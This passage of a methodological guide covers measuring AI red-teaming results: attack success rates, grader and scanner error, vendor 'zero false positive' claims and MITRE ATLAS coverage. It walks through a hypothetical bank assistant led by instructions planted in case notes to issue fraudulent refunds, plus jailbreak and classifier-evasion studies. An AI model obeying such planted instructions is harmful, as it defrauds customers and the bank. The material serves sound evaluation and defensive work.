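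Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each group and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With groups of ten and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 50 attempts give about as much information as 26 independent ones. Kaur recommends reporting this adjustment because many test sets consist of a few templates with small variations. For larger tests, the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes models that separate the sources of variation and estimate how hard each item is.

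An attempt can also directly affect later ones. A planted note may remain in the document store, or the application may block an account after several suspicious messages, so the bank's testers reset the system between attempts. At temperature zero, repeating an identical prompt adds very little information even after a reset.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker reads each reply and adjusts the next attempt, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt. Testers cannot predict how much it will rise from a success rate measured with a fixed list of prompts. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, concluded from its experiments that red teaming can reveal further weaknesses even in systems that address known attacks.

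Under Kaur's definition, testers therefore need to count an adaptive attack as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on AI coding agents, also treats a multi-step adaptive attack as one trial with a fixed budget. Counting the 100 messages separately would make the success rate look tiny and the sample look large.

The bank could give ten testers two hours each, with no shared notes. If four of them open a fraudulent ticket, the success rate is 40 per cent per two-hour campaign, with a Wilson interval of about 17 to 69 per cent. Ten expert campaigns are expensive and still leave a wide interval. The time each successful tester took may be more useful to the bank than the rate, because it gives some idea of the effort an attacker would need.

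A failed campaign is hard to interpret without a positive control, a system on which the attack ought to work. The testers could run the same kind of campaign against a copy of the assistant with its defences switched off. If they nearly always succeed there and always fail against the defended copy, the failures are good evidence that the defences work. If they fail against both, the attack may have been weak.

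### When two rates can be compared

Vendors and researchers often compare success rates to argue that one model is safer or one attack stronger. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. They consider two rates comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the tests measure them accurately (measurement validity).

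Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The new treatment could look better merely because its patients had less time to die. A larger trial would narrow the confidence intervals without making the comparison fairer.

They find a similar problem in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89 per cent for a new attack and 31 per cent for an established one. The established attack got one response per prompt. The new attack got 392, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. A prompt with a 1 per cent chance of success on each response has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. These two figures therefore can't establish whether the new attack is better.

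Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 prompts. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20 per cent at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Much of the increased vulnerability that Huang and colleagues had attributed to certain settings came from drawing many responses and counting the best.

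In another experiment, they sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack technique and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the strongest of 17 attacks reached 88 per cent on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap is not exact. Anyone who claims that an attack is effective after many attempts should show that it works better than repeating the request without the attack.

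Some of those 160 requests are also poor tests of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A high success rate on these requests is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe. The researchers also warn against comparing categories within one test, because the prompts in one may be easier than those in another. Similarly, if a chart of success rates by ATLAS technique shows a higher rate for direct prompt injection than for indirect, the testers may just have written better direct attacks. A grader that makes more mistakes on one system's responses than on another's can also create a false difference between their success rates.

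The paper's six authors all work at Microsoft, and their experiments used models from 2023, but the argument about counting applies to any model. They acknowledge that the argument has a limit, because red teaming doesn't always have to produce a rate. If the bank's testers can reproduce a single fraudulent refund, they have proved that the weakness exists, and the bank can start fixing it without knowing exactly how often the attack works.

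### What a report must state

Kaur cites the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2 as an example of an unclear rate. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, but not the chance that a user would receive one.

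For another team to understand and repeat a result, the report needs at least the following:

- the goals, how the testers chose them, and any they dropped
- the definition of success and the grader that applied it
- the number of successes and the number of attempts, as whole numbers, for each goal
- what counts as one attempt, whether that is a message, a conversation or a whole campaign
- the rule for combining attempts, such as "at least one success in ten"
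- the attacker's access, and the limit on time or queries
- the model's exact version, the system prompt, the tools, the temperature and the date
- the wordings used, how often the testers repeated each one, and what they reset between attempts
- a confidence interval, with a note on whether the attempts were independent

The testers should also log every attempt so that the bank can recalculate a "best of ten" rate as a rate per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often couldn't correct a published comparison without very detailed records, which is partly why they ran their own experiments.

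### Comparing results before and after a fix

Suppose the bank changes the system prompt to stop the assistant from following instructions in case notes. In the original test, the assistant called the refund tool in 10 of 50 attempts. After the change, it does so in 4 of 50. The rate has fallen from 20 to 8 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a rise of 2 percentage points to a fall of 26, so the change may have had no effect. With the same rates in 200 attempts before and 200 after, the interval would be a fall of 5 to 19 points, which is good evidence of an improvement.

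The testers should decide in advance the smallest improvement they want to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 20 to 10 per cent, they need about 200 independent attempts on each version. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent takes about 4,670 attempts on each.

The testers also need to keep everything the same except the fix. Results from three months ago are a poor baseline if the provider has since updated the model. They should alternate between running the old and new versions, with the same goals, settings, grader and number of attempts for each. They should also include genuine refund requests to check that the assistant still handles them.

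Reusing exactly the same prompts can mislead, however, because engineers who have seen them may have blocked those wordings without fixing the weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a similar case, in which developers train a new model on the test questions, so its scores cannot be compared with the old model's. The bank's testers should therefore withhold some wordings from the engineers and use them on both versions. They should also repeat the adaptive campaigns with the same time limit, because an attacker will adapt to the fix.

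The bank needs less of this statistical work when the fix is in ordinary code. If the server now refuses any refund to another customer's account, the testers can request such a refund from it directly, try the obvious variations and read the code that enforces the rule. Fifty attempts through the chat window without a fraudulent ticket would be weaker evidence, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

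## Graders, scanners and false-positive claims

The accuracy of a success rate depends on correctly judging which attempts succeeded. The bank's testers could check all 12 flagged refund tickets by hand, and they found that two were left over from earlier attempts. An overnight run can produce thousands of replies, too many to check this way, so the grader's mistakes will affect the success rate unless someone measures them.

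### How graders decide

The simplest grader is a keyword rule, which usually counts an attempt as a success if the reply contains no refusal phrase, such as "I cannot help with that". It wrongly counts nonsense and jokes, which neither refuse nor help, as successes. Keyword rules also miss real successes. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that said it was willing to produce unethical content. The rule counted the word "unethical" as a refusal and marked the attack as a failure.

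A classifier that sorts replies into harmful and harmless can only detect the kinds of harm its developers trained it on. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) that OpenAI's moderation classifier often missed fake news because it has no category for misinformation. The classifier also classifies the reply without the request, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs.

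A language model used as a grader, often called an LLM judge, receives instructions, the request and the reply, and returns a verdict or a score. It handles unusual wording better, but the result depends on the instructions and on which scores count as a success. One judge in Wan and colleagues' study scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only the top score gave 1.3 per cent. The style of a reply can also affect a judge's verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier research in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent.

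Human graders can weigh context and look things up, but they are slow and don't know everything. The annotator in Wan and colleagues' study could tell whether code would work, but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Seeing the model's reply can also bias graders. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that a dangerous answer makes the same request look more malicious, so graders at Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, rate how harmful a request is before they see the reply.

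The most reliable grader is usually a check of system state, such as searching the database for a new ticket, because it doesn't depend on interpreting a reply. It can still be wrong, as the leftover tickets showed, and it detects only what the testers thought to look for. A search for refund tickets, for example, would not reveal that the assistant had sent a customer's data to an outside server.

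Two graders can also disagree without either making a mistake. When asked for fake news, one model in Wan and colleagues' experiment wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while another classifier and an LLM judge treated it as parody. Whether the story counts as a successful attack depends on the definition of harm, which researchers often leave to the grader. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

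### Four measures of error

Once the testers have settled on a definition, they can compare the grader's verdicts with the correct ones. Four measures describe the errors:

- Sensitivity is the share of successful attempts that the grader flags.
- Specificity is the share of failed attempts that it correctly leaves unflagged.
- The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly flags, which is 100 per cent minus the specificity.
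- The false-discovery share is the share of flags that are false.

Suppose a vendor makes 2,000 attempts, of which 100 truly succeed, and its grader has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. The grader flags 90 of the 100 successes. It also flags 5 per cent of the 1,900 failures, which is another 95. The vendor therefore has 185 flags, more than half of them false, and a measured success rate of 9.25 per cent, nearly twice the true rate of 5 per cent.

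The vendor could describe these results with any of the following figures:

| Possible meaning of "false-positive rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failed attempts that the grader flagged | 95 of 1,900 | 5% |
| Share of all attempts that the grader wrongly flagged | 95 of 2,000 | 4.75% |
| Share of flags that were false | 95 of 185 | 51% |
| Share of reported findings that were false, after people had checked every flag | 0 of 90 | 0% |

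Only the 5 per cent figure is a false-positive rate in the statistical sense. In this case 49 of every 100 alerts are real, but a buyer who reads "5 per cent false positives" will probably expect 95 to be.

The false-discovery share also depends on how often the attacks work. If 1,000 of the 2,000 attempts had succeeded, the same grader would have raised 900 true flags and 50 false ones, so about 5 per cent of its flags would have been wrong. With just 10 successes, about 92 per cent would have been wrong. A vendor that measured its grader on a weak demonstration model can therefore truthfully quote a low share of false flags, even though the share would be higher on a well-defended product.

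"False positive" has another meaning for products that block attacks. Srivastava and colleagues at the IT company Infosys describe it as a harmless input that a system wrongly flags or blocks. For the bank, this would be a genuine customer's refund request that the filter rejects. A filter vendor's false-positive rate therefore measures inconvenience to customers, not errors in a test report.

### How graders compare with human labels

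Wan and colleagues gave eight graders the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under one type of attack. A person had labelled 48 of the replies as successes. For four of the graders, the paper gives enough detail to calculate all the error measures:

| Grader | Successes missed (of 48) | Failures flagged (of 992) | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | False-discovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
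| Keyword rule | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% | 31% |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% | 78% |

All four false-positive rates are below 5 per cent, but between 18 and 78 per cent of the flags are false. OpenAI Moderation gives an overall success rate of 5.6 per cent, close to the 4.6 per cent in the human labels, but only because its many misses and false flags nearly cancel out. A client who tried to fix all 58 flagged cases would waste most of the effort, because most of those flags are false.

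The choice of grader could also change which model looked safer. Human labels showed little difference, with success rates of 4.2 per cent for Llama 2 and 5.0 per cent for Llama 3. HarmBench made Llama 3 look safer, at 4.4 and 1.9 per cent, while OpenAI Moderation made Llama 2 look safer, at 3.5 and 7.7 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a larger reversal in another team's results. With a rule-based grader, a jailbreak's success rate was 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent.

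One author assigned all the human labels in Wan and colleagues' study, so another person might have counted somewhat different successes. The LLM judge that agreed best with those labels had instructions stating what counted as harm. The judges' instructions also differed in other ways, so this is only modest evidence that written criteria help.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six graders on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. Its false-positive rates on the two sets were 5.8 and 3.9 per cent. In the second set, 73 of the 330 replies were successful jailbreaks. The published figures imply that JADES flagged 77 replies as successful and was wrong about 10 of them, or 13 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the replies had been successful,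 the same error rates would have made about 45 per cent of its flags false.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide such problems. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5 per cent accurate on the same 330 replies, but a grader that never flagged anything would have scored 78 per cent. The published figures also imply that 30 of the judge's 85 flags were false. Each of Mu's two sets came from a team that had also developed one of the six graders, which could favour that team's grader. JADES came first on both sets, so its lead probably doesn't depend on such an advantage.

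Some graders err mainly by missing successful attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the research organisation FAR.AI of how well leading models' safeguards resist requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. When checked against 600 human-labelled attempts, FAR.AI's grader wrongly marked 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the successes. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak "universal" if it succeeds in more than 75 per cent of attempts in at least one subject area. If the grader's misses were evenly spread and nobody corrected for them, a jailbreak would need to work about 98 per cent of the time to be counted as universal. The reported totals from random search, such as 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5, are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

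LLM judges may do better when they can see what an agent did. *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, used a judge that read evidence such as logs. People who had not seen the judge's verdicts reviewed 100 of the runs. They agreed with the judge on 96 and considered the other four false positives. About 6 or 11 per cent of the judge's flags were false, depending on how many attacks succeeded, which cannot be worked out from the agreement figures.

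The study also reports a statistical test that found no evidence of systematic error (*p* = 0.125). However, all four disagreements were in the same direction, and 0.125 is the lowest value the test can give with only four. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a tendency to overcount successes.

### Why one study found judges close to guessing

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and used one judge, a version of StrongREJECT, to flag harmful-looking replies. People labelled 6,642 of these. The paper counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless but swaps their percentages. The counts are probably right, because the paper also says that the most harmless rating was the most common. If so, about 78 per cent of the judge's flags were false.

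The researchers then tested four other graders on 2,746 of the labelled replies, half of them harmful. Their accuracy was not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But StrongREJECT had already flagged all these replies, so the set contained few of the plain refusals that are easy to grade. In Wan and colleagues' study, all eight graders rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies, and leaving those out would have made every grader look worse. The near-chance result is therefore good evidence of how graders perform on difficult replies, but not of how they perform in a typical test run.

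Omitting refusals can't explain the whole result, because Mu's second set also left them out and the JailbreakBench judge was still right 85.5 per cent of the time. Performance also varied with the attack and the target model, so a vendor that validated its judge on one system should check it again on the client's.

Attacks that make many attempts give the grader more chances to err. If a grader wrongly flags one failed attempt in 1,000, and its errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag after 1,000 failures. A test that counts any flag as a break would report that false flag as a success. One attack in the study tried up to 10,000 variations of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers allowed for false flags and the lowest afterwards.

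A very low success rate needs similar care. Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to six models and report that an LLM judge flagged violations in under 1 per cent of replies from the two best. A judge with 99 per cent specificity would, on average, wrongly flag about 18 replies from a model that never failed, so a difference between two such models may come entirely from the judge's errors.

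### Scanners for chatbots and model files

Scanners for language models inherit the errors of their graders. In 2024, Brokman and colleagues compared garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval by running about 5,000 prompts against four models and labelling over 1,000 replies by hand. Garak had the highest error rate in detecting successful attacks, at 37 per cent. PyRIT's LLM judges were the most reliable overall. These figures are for versions from the second half of 2024, so they are a poor guide to current releases.

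The types of error they describe are still useful to know. Of the five mistakes they analyse, four are successful attacks counted as failures. In one of these, the target gave both a refusal and a harmful answer, and the judge treated any refusal as a failed attack. The fifth mistake is a false positive. The target properly refused to explain how to hack a school's computers, but Giskard had generated a requirement that the assistant also offer a way to report problems, and marked the refusal as a failure because it didn't. A buyer who looked only at the scanner's summary could not have spotted either of these two mistakes.

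Scanners for model files have a harder task, because malicious files are rare. Suppose 100 of a million files on a public hub are malicious, and a scanner catches all of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,100 alarms, and 99 per cent of them would be false, even though its false-positive rate is only 1 per cent. A vendor can therefore easily make a competitor's scanner look bad by quoting the share of its alarms that were false. For a fair comparison, a buyer needs both scanners' results on the same files, including how many malicious files each one missed.

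The definition of a false alarm can also be unclear. A cautious scanner may flag any unrecognised function in a pickle file. If the function turns out to be harmless, a vendor that promises to detect malware would call the alarm false, but one that promises to enforce a rule against unapproved code would call it correct.

### Correcting a measured success rate

If the testers know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true success rate. The measured rate combines the successes that the grader caught with the failures that it wrongly flagged:

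measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the vendor with 2,000 attempts, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85, which gives the correct 5 per cent.

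*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction that multiplies the measured rate by the share of flags that are true. Here that gives 4.5 per cent, because it removes the false flags but doesn't add back the ten missed successes.

The Rogan–Gladen formula works only if the grader is better than guessing, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. It also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the grader's error rates are the same in the test as in the labelled sample, though the share of successes may differ. Equal error rates are a strong assumption, because the rates in *A Coin Flip for Safety* changed with the attack and the model.

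Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable to grader error. Suppose attacks succeed 5 per cent of the time on each of two models, but one model's long refusals reduce the grader's specificity from 95 to 90 per cent. The measured rates would be 9.25 and 14 per cent, and applying the same correction to both would still leave a false difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one labelled sample for several models without a good reason.

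The correction also adds uncertainty, because the testers have to estimate the grader's error rates. Suppose the vendor's figures of 90 and 95 per cent came from 100 labelled successes and 200 labelled failures. The method that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.4 per cent for the true rate. With 1,000 labelled failures, the interval narrows to about 2.9 to 7.2 per cent. Labelled failures matter most here because most attempts fail, so a small error in the estimated specificity greatly changes the expected number of false flags.

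For a test with 185 flags, it is simpler for people to check every flag and use the estimated sensitivity only to allow for missed successes. The full correction is more useful for runs with thousands of flags, but it corrects only the overall rate and doesn't identify which flags are real.

### What "zero false positives" can mean

A claim of "zero false positives" can be true. If the vendor's staff try to reproduce all 185 flags, discard the 95 false ones and report the other 90, the report contains no false positives. This saves the client's engineers from investigating 95 problems that don't exist. However, the report still omits the ten successful attempts that the grader missed. If those ten were the only ones that reached another customer's account, the client would not learn from the report about the most serious weakness in the test.

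Strict checking can increase the number of misses. The refund attack on the bank's assistant worked in 20 per cent of attempts. A reviewer who tried to reproduce it once and discarded it after a failure would miss it four times out of five. A reviewer who required three successes in a row would discard it more than 99 per cent of the time. A reviewer who made up to ten attempts and accepted a single success would confirm it about 89 per cent of the time. A vendor that says it reproduces every finding should therefore also say how many attempts it makes.

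Reproducing a result doesn't prove that it matters. A tester may get the assistant to reveal part of its system prompt every time, but if that part contains only a greeting and the bank's opening hours, the bank has no weakness to fix. The vendor might still count it as a true positive because the attack worked as described. A claim of "zero false positives" is also hard to apply to harmful text, because reviewers may disagree about whether, for example, a piece of financial advice is dangerous. The claim may then mean only that the vendor agrees with its own reviewers.

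The word "finding" can be misleading too. Dheekonda and colleagues' platform labels results as "findings" automatically, but they acknowledge that LLM judges can exaggerate severity or mistake a partly compliant reply for a full jailbreak. Reviewers can correct a finding's type and severity, and the platform then recalculates its totals. A buyer should therefore ask whether a report was produced before or after this review, and how many of its findings a person checked.

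A vendor may also base the claim on past work, for example by saying that no client has ever found a false positive in its reports. The strength of that evidence depends on how many findings clients checked. An engineer who can't reproduce a problem may also close the ticket without telling the vendor. Even if clients checked 30 findings thoroughly and found no errors, the true share of false findings could be as high as about 10 per cent.

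### Records that would support the claim

To verify a "zero false positives" claim, a buyer needs to see what happened to each flag, including those that the vendor discarded. Besides the details that any reported success rate needs, the vendor should be able to provide:

- evidence that the testers wrote the definition of success before the test
- the grader's version, its instructions and the score that counts as a success
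- a log of every attempt, with the full reply, any tool calls and the grader's verdict
- a list of all flags, showing who reviewed each one, how many times they tried to reproduce it, how often they succeeded and why they kept or discarded it
- evidence from the system itself where it exists, such as the refund ticket or the server log
- the results of a human check on a random sample of unflagged attempts
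- any findings that the client disputed or the vendor later withdrew

With the list of flags, the buyer can calculate the false-discovery share and choose some confirmed findings to reproduce independently. The reviewers should label the unflagged sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, as *SynChain*'s reviewers did.

The check on unflagged attempts is the only item on the list that gives direct evidence about missed successes, and it takes a lot of work. In the example with 2,000 attempts, the ten misses are among 1,815 unflagged attempts, so a random sample of 200 has about a 31 per cent chance of containing none of them. Reviewers can improve their chances by also reading replies that scored just below the cutoff and unflagged attempts at goals that other attempts reached. They should report these results separately because the extra replies are not a random sample. A trial with planted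 flaws can test for misses more directly.

The vendor may need to remove other clients' data before it shares these records, and it may reasonably want to keep its attack prompts confidential. It could still let the buyer inspect the records under supervision. If the vendor kept no record of the flags it discarded, neither side can tell how many were real.

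## What a claim of ATLAS coverage means

Records of every flag can show whether the reported weaknesses are real, but not how much the testers left untried. To show how much they tried, vendors usually quote coverage, the share of a stated list of techniques that the testers tested to a stated depth. The figure means little without the list and the depth. For example, "full ATLAS coverage" could mean that testers ran an attack for every entry that applies to the client, or only that the vendor's software can label a result with any of the 16 tactics.

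### One test, five percentages

The bank's scope table showed ten of the entries that its testers considered. Suppose the full list contains 40 entries that apply to the bank's two systems, and the contract commits the testers to 24 of them. They test all 24, which belong to 18 techniques (some are sub-techniques of the same one) and 12 tactics. Only the totals for ATLAS release 2026.07 in this table are real:

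| What the vendor counts | Result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Entries tested, out of all techniques and sub-techniques | 24 of 178 | 13% |
| Techniques with at least one entry tested, out of all techniques | 18 of 101 | 18% |
| Entries tested, out of those that apply to the bank | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Tactics with at least one entry tested | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Entries tested, out of those in the contract | 24 of 24 | 100% |

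The 100 per cent shows that the testers did what they had promised, but they may have promised too little. The 75 per cent is the easiest figure to inflate. If the testers tried one applicable entry from each of the four remaining tactics, they could claim to cover every tactic after testing only 28 of the 40 applicable entries. A vendor could cover all 16 tactics with 16 entries or fewer, at most 9 per cent of the catalogue.

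The 13 per cent makes the test look worse than it was, because some entries give a tester nothing to attack. In Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000), an attacker reads published material to learn how the victim uses AI. Its three sub-techniques cover journals, pre-print repositories and technical blogs. A tester could search for articles by the bank's engineers in an afternoon and claim all four entries, but the bank has no defence there to test.

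The 60 per cent is the most useful figure for the bank, though it depends on the testers' judgement of which entries apply. If they had ruled out ten awkward entries they had not covered, the same work would have given 24 of 30, or 80 per cent. The bank can check that judgement only if it receives the list of the 138 entries they ruled out. The list can be short, because one reason, such as "neither system has a camera or other sensor", can rule out several entries.

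The vendor also needs a rule for counting parent techniques. Testers who plant an instruction in a case note have tested Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), and they could claim its parent, LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), as a second entry. Counting parents is acceptable if the vendor includes them in both the numerator and the denominator and says so.

### Attacks that the testers ran and labels that they added

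All five entries in this table might appear in green on a vendor's coverage chart. The numbers are again invented.

| ATLAS entry | What the testers did | Variants | Attempts | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001 | Planted instructions in case notes and help articles | 5 wordings in each | 100 | Outside user for notes, insider for articles |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, AML.T0099 | Added this label to the same attempts | None of its own | None of its own | As above |
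| Evade AI Model, AML.T0015 | Altered 200 frauds that the classifier stops | 2 limits on the change in amount | 800 | Full access to a copy, then ordinary customer |
| Unsafe AI Artifacts, AML.T0011.000 | Uploaded a model file with a harmless marker | 2 file formats | 2 | Insider |
| Denial of AI Service, AML.T0029 | Read the settings that limit requests | None | 0 | Configuration only |

AML.T0099 also fits the planted instructions, but the second label adds no evidence. If four of the bank's 24 entries are second labels like this, the testers ran separate attacks for only 20, and coverage of the applicable entries falls from 60 to 50 per cent. The bank excluded Denial of AI Service from the test, so it isn't among the 24, but a vendor that counted a review of settings as coverage would include it.

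More attempts don't always make a test deeper. Two uploads may be enough to show whether the bank's server runs code hidden in those two file formats, because the program that loads the files should behave the same way each time, unlike a language model. The number of labels is also a poor guide to the amount of work, since the 674 attacks on Llama Scout carried only two labels.

A single green box for AML.T0015 would also hide differences due to access, such as the gap between the 5 and 62 per cent success rates in the earlier evasion example.

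### Variants behind one identifier

MITRE has met the same problem with ATT&CK. Companies often use a heatmap, a grid with the covered techniques in green, to show which ATT&CK techniques their security software can detect. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a more detailed measure from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre with industry members. The measure divides each technique into implementations, or distinct ways of carrying it out.

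Feffer's example is an attacker who creates a scheduled task, which makes a Windows computer run a program at a chosen time. The attacker could use the PowerShell scripting language, edit the Windows Registry directly, type a command or supply a task definition in a file. These methods leave different traces, so a rule that detects one may miss the others. If MITRE knows of eight implementations and a company's rules detect two, the company has 2/8 implementation coverage. A company that detects all eight would show the same green box.

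The centre also scores each detection on robustness, which is how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid, and precision, which is how well the signal separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for one file name may be precise but fail when the attacker renames the file. A prompt filter that blocks only the wording in last year's test report has the same weakness.

A single ATLAS identifier can cover many variants of an attack such as prompt injection. *SoK* combines 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions, and a tester could file the prompt injections among them under AML.T0051 or its sub-techniques. That total exaggerates the variety, because many of the instructions are competition entries, and in two of the competitions only about 2 per cent of entries achieved their aim. The paper's six classes, which group attacks by how the attacker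 constructs the text, are more useful for planning a test.

Suppose an attacker's text can reach the bank's assistant through case notes, help articles or the account records that the lookup tool returns. These three routes and the six classes of wording give 18 combinations. The testers used two routes, so they covered at most 12 combinations, and only two if all five of their wordings belong to one class. The bank learns far more from "2 of 18" than from a green box, even though 18 is the testers' own estimate and each combination allows many different wordings.

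MITRE built its catalogue of implementations from ATT&CK and Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests, and used a language model to break the material into steps. The catalogue describes ATT&CK techniques, so someone testing against ATLAS would have to write a similar list of variants. Even a test that scored 8/8 would cover only the recorded implementations.

### What three vendors' mappings count

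Promptfoo, which makes the testing tool of the same name, publishes a mapping by tactic. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* lists "mapped checks" for 15 of the 16 tactics and marks AI Model Access as a coverage gap with no direct checks. Showing the gap is good practice, but further down Promptfoo claims that a suggested configuration "tests your AI system against all MITRE ATLAS tactics", which contradicts the table.

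The gap also shows how arbitrary a count of tactics can be. Every promptfoo test needs access to the model to send it a prompt, so another vendor with identical software could have marked AI Model Access as covered.

Some of the 15 mapped tactics have weaker support than they appear to have in the table. In ATLAS, Resource Development means that an attacker creates, buys or steals resources for an attack, such as accounts, infrastructure or AI models. Promptfoo maps this tactic to checks of whether the target will help with cybercrime, illegal drugs or weapons of mass harm. A chatbot that writes malware might help an attacker develop a capability, so the cybercrime check has some connection with the tactic. The drugs check may still be worth running, but it belongs under harmful content because it has no connection with Resource Development.

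Promptfoo's mapping for AI Attack Staging is partly right. MITRE's definition includes training a stand-in model, poisoning the target model and crafting adversarial data. Promptfoo's four checks cover hidden characters, excessive agency, false statements and indirect prompt injection, so they include crafted inputs but not training a stand-in model or poisoning the target. The check for indirect prompt injection is also listed under Initial Access and Exfiltration, so one kind of attack counts toward three tactics.

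Promptfoo also maps checks to Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), which it describes as manipulating fine-tuning data or the documents a model retrieves. Testers at the bank could plant a document to test the retrieval case, but no prompt to the assistant would show whether a dishonest customer can corrupt the fraud classifier's labels.

The mapping for BlackIce, the Databricks toolkit, is more precise because it uses techniques. Kaplan and colleagues match the toolkit's six groups of abilities to nine different technique identifiers and write of "comprehensive coverage" across domains such as prompt injection, data leakage and supply-chain integrity. A hurried buyer could easily read this as a claim of comprehensive ATLAS coverage, which they don't make. Nine techniques are 14 per cent of the 66 in the September 2025 release and 9 per cent of the 101 in release 2026.07. The mapping also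 wrongly lists one of the nine, Unsafe AI Artifacts, as technique AML.T0011, when in MITRE's file it is sub-technique AML.T0011.000.

A toolkit's mapping lists what its programs can do, so it doesn't show what a tester did with them. A skilled tester could use BlackIce to cover more entries than its mapping lists, because the mapping leaves out some of the toolkit's attacks. Coverage would be lower if a careless tester ran only a single scan.

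Mindgard (2025), which sells automated red teaming, announced that it had "aligned" its attack library with ATLAS and could report results across 14 tactics. The announcement describes ATLAS as having 56 techniques but doesn't say how many the library tests. It also praises ATLAS for covering the entire attack chain, from Reconnaissance to Impact, but this describes MITRE's catalogue, not the product.

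Mindgard says that to use the product, "all you need is an inference endpoint", the address at which a model accepts requests. Like the bank's chat window, an endpoint gives testers no access to training data or model files. A client that wants those tested has to arrange it separately.

None of the three mappings gives the number of variants or attempts that a label represents. The mappings are useful for choosing tools and asking vendors more precise questions, but they can't show how well anyone tested a particular system.

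### When the catalogue changes

Mindgard's totals were already out of date in December 2025, the date on a copy of the announcement published by one of its investors. ATLAS had 15 tactics and 66 techniques by September and, according to Vectra AI, 16 tactics and 84 techniques by November. Mindgard probably wrote the text for an earlier release. A product that reported on all 14 tactics in that release would have covered 14 of 16 by the end of the year with no change to its software.

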